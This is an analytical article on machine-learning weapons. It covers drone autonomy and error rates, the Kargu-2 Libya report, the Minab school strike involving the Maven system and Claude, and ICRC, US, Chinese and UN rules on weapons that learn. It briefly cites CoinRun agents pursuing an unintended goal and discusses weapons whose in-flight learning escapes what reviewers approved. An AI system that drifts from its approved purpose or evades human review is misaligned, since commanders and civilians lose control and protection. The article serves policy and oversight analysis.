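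| Following | Keeps the object that the pilot marked in the centre of the picture | It slips onto another vehicle or the background |
| Selection | Picks a recognised object and attacks it without a pilot's choice | It attacks an object with a wrong label |

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of a Russian drone, the V2U, that may perform all four. The agency said the drone could search for targets and select them without a pilot. Wreckage can reveal a drone's camera, its computer and sometimes its software, but not how many earlier attacks hit the wrong target. An army also has reasons to exaggerate what its enemy's weapons can do.

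### Hit rates are not error rates

Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The gain would probably be much larger for new pilots than for experienced units. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, told Reuters in October 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30–50% of their drones, and new pilots with as few as 10%. He predicted that drones with AI would reach about 80%.

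These figures do not measure target recognition. If 75 of 100 drones hit the vehicles their pilots marked, the other 25 may have crashed in a field or hit a bus, and the pilots may have marked some of the 75 vehicles by mistake. The figures also do not come from a controlled comparison. If commanders give the new drones to their best crews, part of the improvement is due to the crews.

Recognition rates are much lower. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who says that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. This is compatible with a hit rate of 80%, since following a tank that a pilot has already found is much easier than finding one hidden under a net.

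Livingstone also reports that Maven, a US military AI programme, was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for people. Bloomberg had published the same figures in 2024, for recognising tanks, and added that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Newer models may well do better, but the drop in snow is still one of the few public figures on how a change in conditions has affected a military recognition system outside a laboratory.

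### Retraining, and whether drones learn in flight

According to Bondar, Ukrainian developers favour small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain them quickly when conditions change. They have plenty of footage to choose from. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected two million hours of it by December 2024, Reuters reported.

To judge a drone described as retrained "quickly", an outsider would need to know how many days passed between new footage and a new version, what tests the new version went through, and which labels changed. Laboratory experiments suggest that some labels would change for the worse. Battlefield footage is also biased towards the places where crews chose to fly.

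Bondar and Reuters describe models that developers retrain between missions, but neither mentions an attack drone whose network changes its weights in flight. This is weak evidence that no such drone exists, since a maker would have good reason to keep the feature secret. But the feature is probably rare, because a drone that destroys itself on its target gets no reliable feedback to learn from.

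Following a target can involve a more modest kind of adaptation. A tank grows larger in the picture and turns as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep refreshing its stored view of it. A simple rule for each new frame is

*new view = (1 − r) × old view + r × current picture*

If *r* is 0.1 and a truck blocks the camera for ten frames, about a third of a second on an ordinary camera, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original view is left. The rest shows the truck, so the drone may follow the truck instead. Better software stops refreshing the view when the picture suddenly stops matching it.

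This stored view is retained state, and the recognition network's weights don't change. In some designs, though, the view is a small filter that the software retrains on each frame, which is close to online learning. The filter lasts for one flight and affects only one target. Someone who says that drones "learn during missions" may mean only this.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known account of an autonomous attack is a few sentences in a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo. The report described fighting a year earlier, in which forces of the Tripoli government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering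 munitions.

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. According to the Panel, the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". It called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The wording does not establish whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone by itself. Because of the "or", the sentence does not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. "Remotely engaged" could describe a drone under a person's control, and what a weapon was programmed to do may differ from how someone used it. The Panel did not identify anyone killed or wounded by a Kargu-2 operating by itself, report a malfunction, or say that a trained model had chosen a target.

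Some news outlets nevertheless ran headlines in 2021 saying that a drone had hunted down a human without orders. Later writers described the first known victim of an autonomous weapon, or a drone that went out of control, but the Panel reported neither. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, said in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, and its advertising had promoted the drone's autonomy and machine learning. The drone may therefore have attacked autonomously in Libya, but nobody has publicly established that it did.

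### Loitering munitions and unpredictability

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, and Tom Watts compared the technical features of 24 loitering munitions and examined how armies had used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

Bode and Watts argue that automated and autonomous functions have made it less certain how much operators control particular attacks. Makers generally say that a person approves each strike, but some of the munitions seem technically able to attack without that approval, so the person's role may depend on a setting or an order that outsiders cannot see. They are also concerned about the use of these weapons against people and in towns, where a munition's surroundings can change between launch and impact.

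Much of this would be true without machine learning. If a munition uses a hand-written rule to home in on radar signals, its operator can't be sure which radar will switch on or who will be standing next to it.

The study relies on public sources, including manufacturers' own descriptions, so it is better evidence of what these weapons are built to do than of what they did in a particular attack. It does not include a failure rate per flight and cannot show that munitions with more autonomy hit the wrong target more often.

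### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US strike had hit it with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from 156 to at least 175.

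A Tomahawk missile hit the school, according to Just Security, and US officers had reportedly prepared the coordinates for the strike. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, but the case is relevant because a learned system was somewhere in the chain of decisions, and many people have since tried to explain the strike.

That system was the Maven Smart System, which the US military used to plan the campaign. This software platform, built mainly by the data company Palantir, combines many streams of data, and one version also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes the platform from the rest of the Maven programme, which also includes models that recognise targets in images. A poor accuracy figure for those models therefore doesn't show whether the platform went wrong in the Minab case.

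Accounts largely agree that the information was outdated. The school building had once belonged to an Iranian naval base. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) found from satellite images that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that a play area was visible by 2017. The military database still listed it as a military site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

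Even a perfect program could have recommended the school if its data listed the building as a naval facility. The weapon's instructions had not kept up with changes in its surroundings, as when families return to a field where a landmine is still buried. The failure was also foreseeable. Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings, built into the targeting software, to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises their account, which attributes the decision to "expediency".

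### Who or what was to blame

Early accounts differed about what the attackers had meant to hit. One person told The Washington Post that the school had been on the target list as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the missile had gone astray or officials had mistaken the school for the depot.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had built up target lists over the years and missed the new walls and the public traces of a school. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing satellite images or searching the internet could have revealed the school. Software that compares images was available for targets that reviewers flagged, but it is unclear whether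 anyone asked for this check.

In September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for the software. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had taken in the old record and included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day. They said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. EconoTimes, summarising the investigation, stresses that it did not describe software ordering or carrying out the attack.

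Palantir has rejected blame and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company may be right if it means that the program worked as designed, and that would not conflict with Bloomberg's account. Former officials likewise told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such systems had largely performed as programmed. Software that works as designed can still pass along an old mistake faster, to people who have less time to notice it.

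Accounts conflict over whether Maven made a difference. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site was probably already on a target list, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. If the site was already listed, the strike might have happened without either. But the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and three people familiar with its procedures said that older targets may not have been rechecked at that speed. A slower campaign might have left time to recheck them. Rerunning the software cannot settle whether Maven made a difference, because the answer depends on what people would have done with the extra time.

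### What Claude did

Reports disagree about what Claude did. Albergotti describes a model that scanned and summarised documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) says Maven used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. The Decoder credits Claude itself with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day. The explanation needed would be very different if Claude put the school on a target list than if it summarised an old file.

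Anthropic could not clear this up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that "we don't know exactly how these models were used", because the company has no access to that information. He also said he thought the Pentagon had kept to the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web considers the two statements hard to reconcile, though they don't quite contradict each other, since someone can know that people approve every target without knowing what a model contributed. But Amodei could not check either point in this case, and knowing that a person approved a target doesn't explain why they approved it.

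Claude was no longer part of the system by October, according to Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying "It's already been replaced" and reports that the change had no operational impact. Investigators could not determine what the old model did in February by studying the new one. They would need a copy of the version used then and the text it received. They would also need the answer it gave that day, since a rerun might produce a different one.

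More generally, each possible cause leaves different traces:

| Possible cause | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Old record | The database entry as it stood on the day, and every earlier change to it |
| Maven's recommendation | The software version, its inputs and its output, and a rerun with the record corrected |
| Claude's summary or suggestion | The model version, the documents it received and the text it produced |
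| Hurried approval | What reviewers saw, how long they looked and which warnings they dismissed |
| Missile off course | The planned coordinates and the points of impact |

Several rows can be true at once. For example, if the system no longer recommended the school as a target when rerun with the corrected record, the old record would be a cause of the recommendation, but the reviewers could still have stopped the strike.

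### Official findings

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026. Some articles say its investigators "found" outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. These statements come from officials who described the unpublished inquiry, so outsiders cannot check what the investigators examined or how sure they were.

The delay came despite early information. On 12 March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to a New York Times report that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

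The UN mission publicly concluded who struck the school and with what weapon. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that legal judgement does not establish what part, if any, software played.

### Failures without a record of attempts

By early April the campaign had reportedly hit 13,000 targets. Nobody has published how many of the other targets were wrong, so comparing Minab with that total can't show that mistakes were very rare. A 1% error rate would mean 130 wrong targets. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse may never become known, because it doesn't draw journalists and satellite analysts as a strike on a school does.

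*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the US military's early use of AI in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when AI was introduced. This counts against the simple claim that AI makes strikes safer, but a comparison over time doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes, the rules for approving them and the places attacked can change in the same period.

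Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. The Washington Post reports that the AI tools in the Iran campaign also evaluate strikes once they are under way. If the tools used the same outdated record for that evaluation, they could count a destroyed school as a destroyed naval building.

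A check would need new evidence from outside the targeting system, but it would not have to cover every strike. Reviewers could pick 300 of the 13,000 targets at random and establish what had been at each. If none were wrong, the rule of three would put the share of wrong targets among all 13,000 below about 1%. If nine were wrong, the best estimate would be 3%, or about 390 targets.

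## What lawyers and governments conclude from the evidence

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to aim at military targets and limit harm to civilians, but it sets no maximum error rate for weapons. Lawyers disagree about how much someone must know about a machine-learning weapon to meet these requirements. Some think good test results can be enough, while others think the user must also understand why the weapon acts as it does.

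### The Red Cross argument

The ICRC argues that existing law already prohibits some learned weapons. Its position paper of March 2026, an updated version of one from October 2025, reaches this conclusion in five steps:

1. **An existing ban.** Customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Lawyers call such weapons indiscriminate by nature.
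2. **Judgement in advance.** The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose its individual targets. That person therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.
3. **Opacity.** Users cannot make this judgement if they are unable to understand, predict or explain the weapon's output. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing".
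4. **Change.** Learning makes the problem worse if it alters the weapon after an attack has begun, because the weapon may then use force in circumstances its user did not foresee.
5. **Conclusion.** Such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and a new treaty should ban it explicitly.

The ICRC's conclusion would make the weapon itself illegal, not just its misuse. A rifle, by contrast, is not indiscriminate by nature, although a soldier can fire it blindly into a crowd. The test is whether a user could comply with the law in all the normal or expected circumstances of use. A state that planned to use the munition only in empty desert could show this more easily than one that planned to use it near towns.

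The fourth step depends on when an attack begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, but acknowledges that lawyers disagree. On the ICRC's view, if the munition changes its weights 20 minutes into the flight, the change happens during an attack that began at launch. On the rival view, the attack begins only when the munition picks out a vehicle, so the change happens before the attack. The commander has no chance to reconsider in either case.

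In its paper's summary, the ICRC describes opaque systems as only "potentially" indiscriminate by nature, but it is more definite in the main text. Its proposed ban also has two versions. One covers weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict *or* explain, which in ordinary English means weapons that fail on all three counts. The other version uses *and*, so failing on one count could be enough. The munition's frozen network would probably be legal under the first version, because engineers can measure how often it is wrong. It might be illegal under the second, because nobody can read the rule it follows. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for argument in both versions.

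The ICRC would object to autonomous attacks on some types of target even if the weapon recognized them perfectly. A tank is a military target by nature, but a truck becomes one only because of how people use it, and that use may change between launch and attack. The ICRC therefore wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. A wounded or surrendering soldier may look much like one who is still fighting.

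### Uncertainty, test results and explanation

One reply to the ICRC is that no weapon's effects are certain. Suppose half of a gun's shells land within 50 metres of the aiming point. In a common model of such errors, the share that lands more than *r* metres away is

*share = 2^(−(r/50)²)*

One shell in 16 lands more than 100 metres away, and about one in 65,000 lands more than 200 metres away. The gunner cannot predict where a particular shell will land, but a commander can use these figures to keep fire away from a clinic.

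The munition's labelling errors do not become rarer with distance in this way. If it mistakes a bus for a tank, the bus may be anywhere in the search box. The commander needs to know which vehicles the network mislabels, and in what conditions, to choose a place and time where these mistakes are unlikely. Uncertainty is therefore acceptable if someone has measured it and the user can act on the result.

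The ICRC is more sceptical about complex swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities. It finds it hard to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects. Perhaps nobody has measured the probabilities for the situation the swarm will meet, or for the weights a learning weapon will have when it attacks. That is a better objection than the reliance on probabilities itself, since artillery crews rely on them too.

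A related reply is that measured reliability can make explanation unnecessary. As long as the test resembles the conditions of use, the limit on the munition's true error rate holds however opaque the network is. It is useful for a commander to know that the network mislabels fewer than 2.4% of vehicles on these roads in summer, even without knowing how it recognises a tank. But a network with a low average error rate could still mislabel every bus, so testers need to break down the results by kinds of vehicle and conditions that a commander can recognise. Explanations can help engineers find out which of these distinctions matter.

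Governments have moved towards this second reply. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from the expert group that discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It would prohibit the use of a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in the circumstances of use. Unlike the ICRC's proposal, this prohibition does not mention explanation. The draft addresses understanding only in weaker recommendations, for example that states should provide understandable controls and make sure that people know what the weapon can and cannot do.

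### Comparison with human decisions

Soldiers also make mistakes and often cannot reliably explain why they fired. Nobody can read a decision rule in a soldier's brain, so it may seem unfair to require that a machine have a readable one.

This comparison is a good argument against requiring a complete explanation of every output, but a weaker one for treating the machine like a soldier. An army can question soldiers, retrain them and put them on trial, and the threat of a trial may make them more careful. The GGE on LAWS draft places legal duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and never on machines. The person who launched the munition therefore still has to answer for the attack, and needs enough information beforehand to do so.

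A tired soldier's mistake may affect one checkpoint, but every munition in a batch has the same network, so all of them may mistakenly attack the same kind of bus. However, engineers can study the mistake by running the network on the same image a thousand times, which they cannot do with a soldier.

It is also unclear how good a machine would have to be. An international tribunal has required human attackers to have a "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, and some armed forces require "reasonable certainty". A network produces scores rather than beliefs, and those scores may be badly calibrated. Some specialists propose that a machine should do at least as well as a trained human operator, but this does not specify what to compare. If a human crew and a munition each attack the wrong vehicle once in 100 times, but the munition's mistakes are all school buses, their equal error rates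 are not a good reason to treat them as equally acceptable.

### Predictable weapons can still do great harm

Predictability does not protect civilians from someone who wants to attack them. A government could send munitions against every vehicle in a rebel town and know quite accurately how many people they would kill. Predictability also does little to protect civilians when a weapon's instructions are wrong. Cruise missiles are among the most predictable weapons, and two of them destroyed the school in Minab.

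This is an argument against relying on predictability alone, and the ICRC does not do so. It proposes a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the area, duration and scale of use, and wants them kept away from civilians and supervised by a person who can stop them.

However, its definition and the expert group's draft both have a large gap, because they leave out programs that recommend targets to people, such as Maven. The ICRC deals with such programs in separate work. Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the software in the Minab case.

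### What a weapons review has to establish

A weapons review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to carry one out when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not prescribe a method. Only a handful of states are known to conduct reviews. One is the United States, which is not a party to the treaty but has a review programme that predates it.

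A traditional legal review focuses on a weapon's physical effects, such as whether a bullet causes unnecessary suffering. The soldier who fires the bullet is responsible for telling a tank from a bus. If a neural network does that instead, the reviewer also has to consider whether its users can follow the rules on choosing targets. For this, the reviewer needs evidence from engineers about error rates in particular conditions, which a lawyer may have trouble judging.

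Learning after fielding adds a harder problem, since the reviewer has to approve behaviour that does not exist yet. A single review before fielding would be enough only if

*all behaviour that learning could produce ⊆ all behaviour that the law allows*

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. With frozen weights and no memory, the reviewer has one network to assess, though it may still meet unfamiliar images. With unrestricted online learning, the reviewer would need to know what the weapon might encounter, how each encounter might change its weights and what the new weights would do. Legal scholars who have examined this task doubt that anyone could complete it, except for very tightly limited systems.

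Engineers can make the left-hand side smaller by limiting what can change, as in the wind-compensating drone or a munition whose learning can only cancel attacks. A reviewer could reasonably approve this kind of learning in advance.

### Reviewing a weapon again and again

For weapons with fewer limits, many lawyers favour repeated reviews. Reviewers would approve a weapon in its initial form for a limited set of situations, then periodically check what it had learned. Its developers would monitor it in use and report problems so that the state could correct or withdraw it.

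The legal basis for reviewing a weapon again after it changes is fairly solid. States that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally, and this should apply whether an engineer or the weapon's own software made the change. Repeated checks also help commanders meet a separate duty to do everything feasible to verify their targets.

A weapon that keeps learning after it is approved can become less accurate before its next review. Suppose a fleet of reusable drones attacks 20 vehicles a day, and 1% of the attacks target the wrong vehicle when reviewers approve it. If the drones learn something the next day that raises this share to 5%, they will have made about 24 additional wrong attacks by the time of a review 30 days later. A daily check would limit the number to about one, provided it caught the change. Article 36 requires a state to assess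 a weapon before using it, and a later review cannot undo an attack.

For this reason, some scholars who have studied repeated reviews accept them only within limits that depend on the legal risk. Long intervals between reviews may be acceptable for a drone that learns to save its battery, but they are much harder to justify for one that learns which vehicles to attack. A munition that destroys itself on its target cannot be reviewed again after use, so everything it can learn in flight has to be acceptable at the first review.

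The same scholars distinguish between improving a weapon's method and changing its purpose. In their example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets learns to aim slightly ahead of moving ones. Its method has improved, but its purpose is still to locate and shoot targets. If this distinction holds, a reviewer can approve the purpose once and pay less attention to later improvements in method.

It holds reasonably well for aiming and flying, where people can state the purpose separately from the method, but not for target recognition. The instruction "attack tanks" may stay the same throughout a mission, but the weights determine which vehicles count as tanks, and changing the weights can make cattle trucks count too. The reward in the CoinRun experiment also stayed the same, and the designers still misjudged what the agents had learned to pursue.

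Even a real improvement in how a weapon attacks can change who gets hurt. A drone might learn that tanks are easiest to hit when they stop at crossroads. It would attack the same targets and miss less often, but more of its strikes would land where civilians gather. A reviewer therefore needs to look at the effects of a change as well as its purpose.

Iterative assessment extends repeated review to a weapon's whole life. Lawyers and engineers would settle the permitted uses during design, check the test plan against them, and reconsider them after trials, after each update and when the weapon moves to a new region. The GGE on LAWS draft recommends a milder version, with legal reviews and testing before deployment and, where applicable, throughout the weapon's life. It also recommends reviewing any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon selects targets or on its expected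 effects.

Someone would have to decide which of the munition's monthly updates reach that threshold. A list of changed labels would be a better guide than the size of the change to the weights, which was also a poor guide for the thermal drone detector. If a hundred labels changed and all involved tractors in fog, commanders might need only a new instruction, but the update should be stopped if ten labels changed from ambulance to tank.

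### China, the United States and AI developers

China's position sounds strict and would ban very little. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They act without human control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of the conditions and the target.
- They evolve, meaning that they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

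The last characteristic comes close to the ICRC's concern about learning during an attack. But China's definition covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. A munition that updated its weights in flight would still fall outside the definition if its operator could call it back by radio. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five, since it could attack their own side and they could not stop it.

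The United States regulates its weapons through Directive 3000.09, a Defense Department policy issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires realistic testing, including against an opponent who adapts, and new tests after changes to the system. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version still applied in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its contract with the department.

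Retesting works better for weapons that are updated monthly than for weapons that learn online. The directive has no general ban on weapons that learn in flight, but the makers of such a weapon would have to show by testing that it works as intended, which would be very hard without limiting what it can learn.

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the most advanced models were not reliable enough for this, though he thought such weapons might one day be important for defence. His judgement deserves some weight, because a company has little commercial reason to understate what its product can do. But he was writing about the models of that time and gave no error rate, so his judgement does not show how reliable a model would have to be.

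OpenAI's contract barred the use of the company's models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but that phrase does not by itself require a person to approve each attack. How much the contract prevents therefore depends largely on how the department interprets its own policy.

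### The UN clause on learning during a mission

Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should make sure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The group agreed on the draft only provisionally, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was.

Participants at a consultation in January 2026 were concerned about the word "significantly", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The word leaves each state to decide how much change is too much. Without it, though, a ban on any change to the mission would cover a lot of harmless software. A drone that shortens its route because of wind has changed something about its mission, and perhaps so has one that updates its stored view of a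 tank as it gets closer.

The term "mission parameters" may be the bigger weakness. It plainly covers the search area, the time limit and the list of target types, but much less clearly covers the model's weights. If the munition learns in flight to label cattle trucks as tanks, its target list still contains only tanks, and its makers could claim that no parameter has changed. A clause on changes in which objects the weapon will attack would deal with this directly.

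The clause also does not cover retraining between missions, because people do the retraining. That retraining falls under the recommendation to review significant modifications. In January, some participants wanted the text to require new training and technical support whenever an AI system changes, and a few objected that reviews and testing were only recommendations.

The draft, the ICRC's proposal and the two national policies would treat three versions of the munition differently:

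| Rule | Frozen weights | New weights every month | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC's proposed ban | Depends on what "sufficiently" means | The same, for each version | Probably banned |
| China's five characteristics | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable if someone can stop it |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Test before fielding | Test again after changes | No general ban, but hard to test |
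| UN draft of December 2025 | Allowed if users can anticipate and limit the effects | Review if the impact is significant | States should prevent significant changes to mission parameters |

The expert group's chair circulated further versions in June, July and September 2026, according to a list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. On 3 September the chair told delegates that the latest version used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were ambiguous. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that the change affected paragraph 37(D). That paragraph is probably the machine-learning clause, which was item C in the December list before the chair split an earlier item in two.

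The new word could be an improvement, because "significantly" suggests that the size of a change matters. Lawyers usually call a fact material if it could affect a decision, however small it is. The toy detector's score for the cattle truck only just passed the threshold, but that was enough to make the truck a target. A court or a reviewer could still read the two words the same way, and the chair described the changes to the paragraph as mainly stylistic.

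Another change affects explanation. The December draft recommended ensuring that people understand a weapon's abilities and limits. The chair said in September that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that under the new text people need only be *able* to understand. This is more realistic, since no government can guarantee what an operator has understood. It is also a weaker standard, because armed forces could meet it by providing a good manual even if no operator read it.

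### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Most of the governments that spoke on 3 September were ready to accept the chair's text or something close to it. South Korea, France and Canada could accept it as it stood, and Japan and Australia broadly supported it. Austria and Switzerland called it a minimum. Britain wanted it to be legally and operationally sound and expected legal and technical experts to discuss its principles further. France and Portugal pointed out that the group was not negotiating a treaty.

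The chair had already removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, the chair later told a United Nations committee. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticized the report for not fully reflecting the progress made, but judged it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

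The convention's member states then had to decide at a review conference in November what to do with it. In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted to finish a year earlier (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

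The conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the proposal was weakened on the final night. The planned protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" this instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

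The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

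Russia is right that existing law applies to machine-learning weapons, and nearly everyone in the talks agrees. Participants disagree about whether that law is specific enough. It prohibits indiscriminate weapons but does not specify whether a weapon whose network changes in flight counts as indiscriminate, or how many tests would show that it does not. Each government answers these questions for its own weapons, in reviews it does not have to publish.
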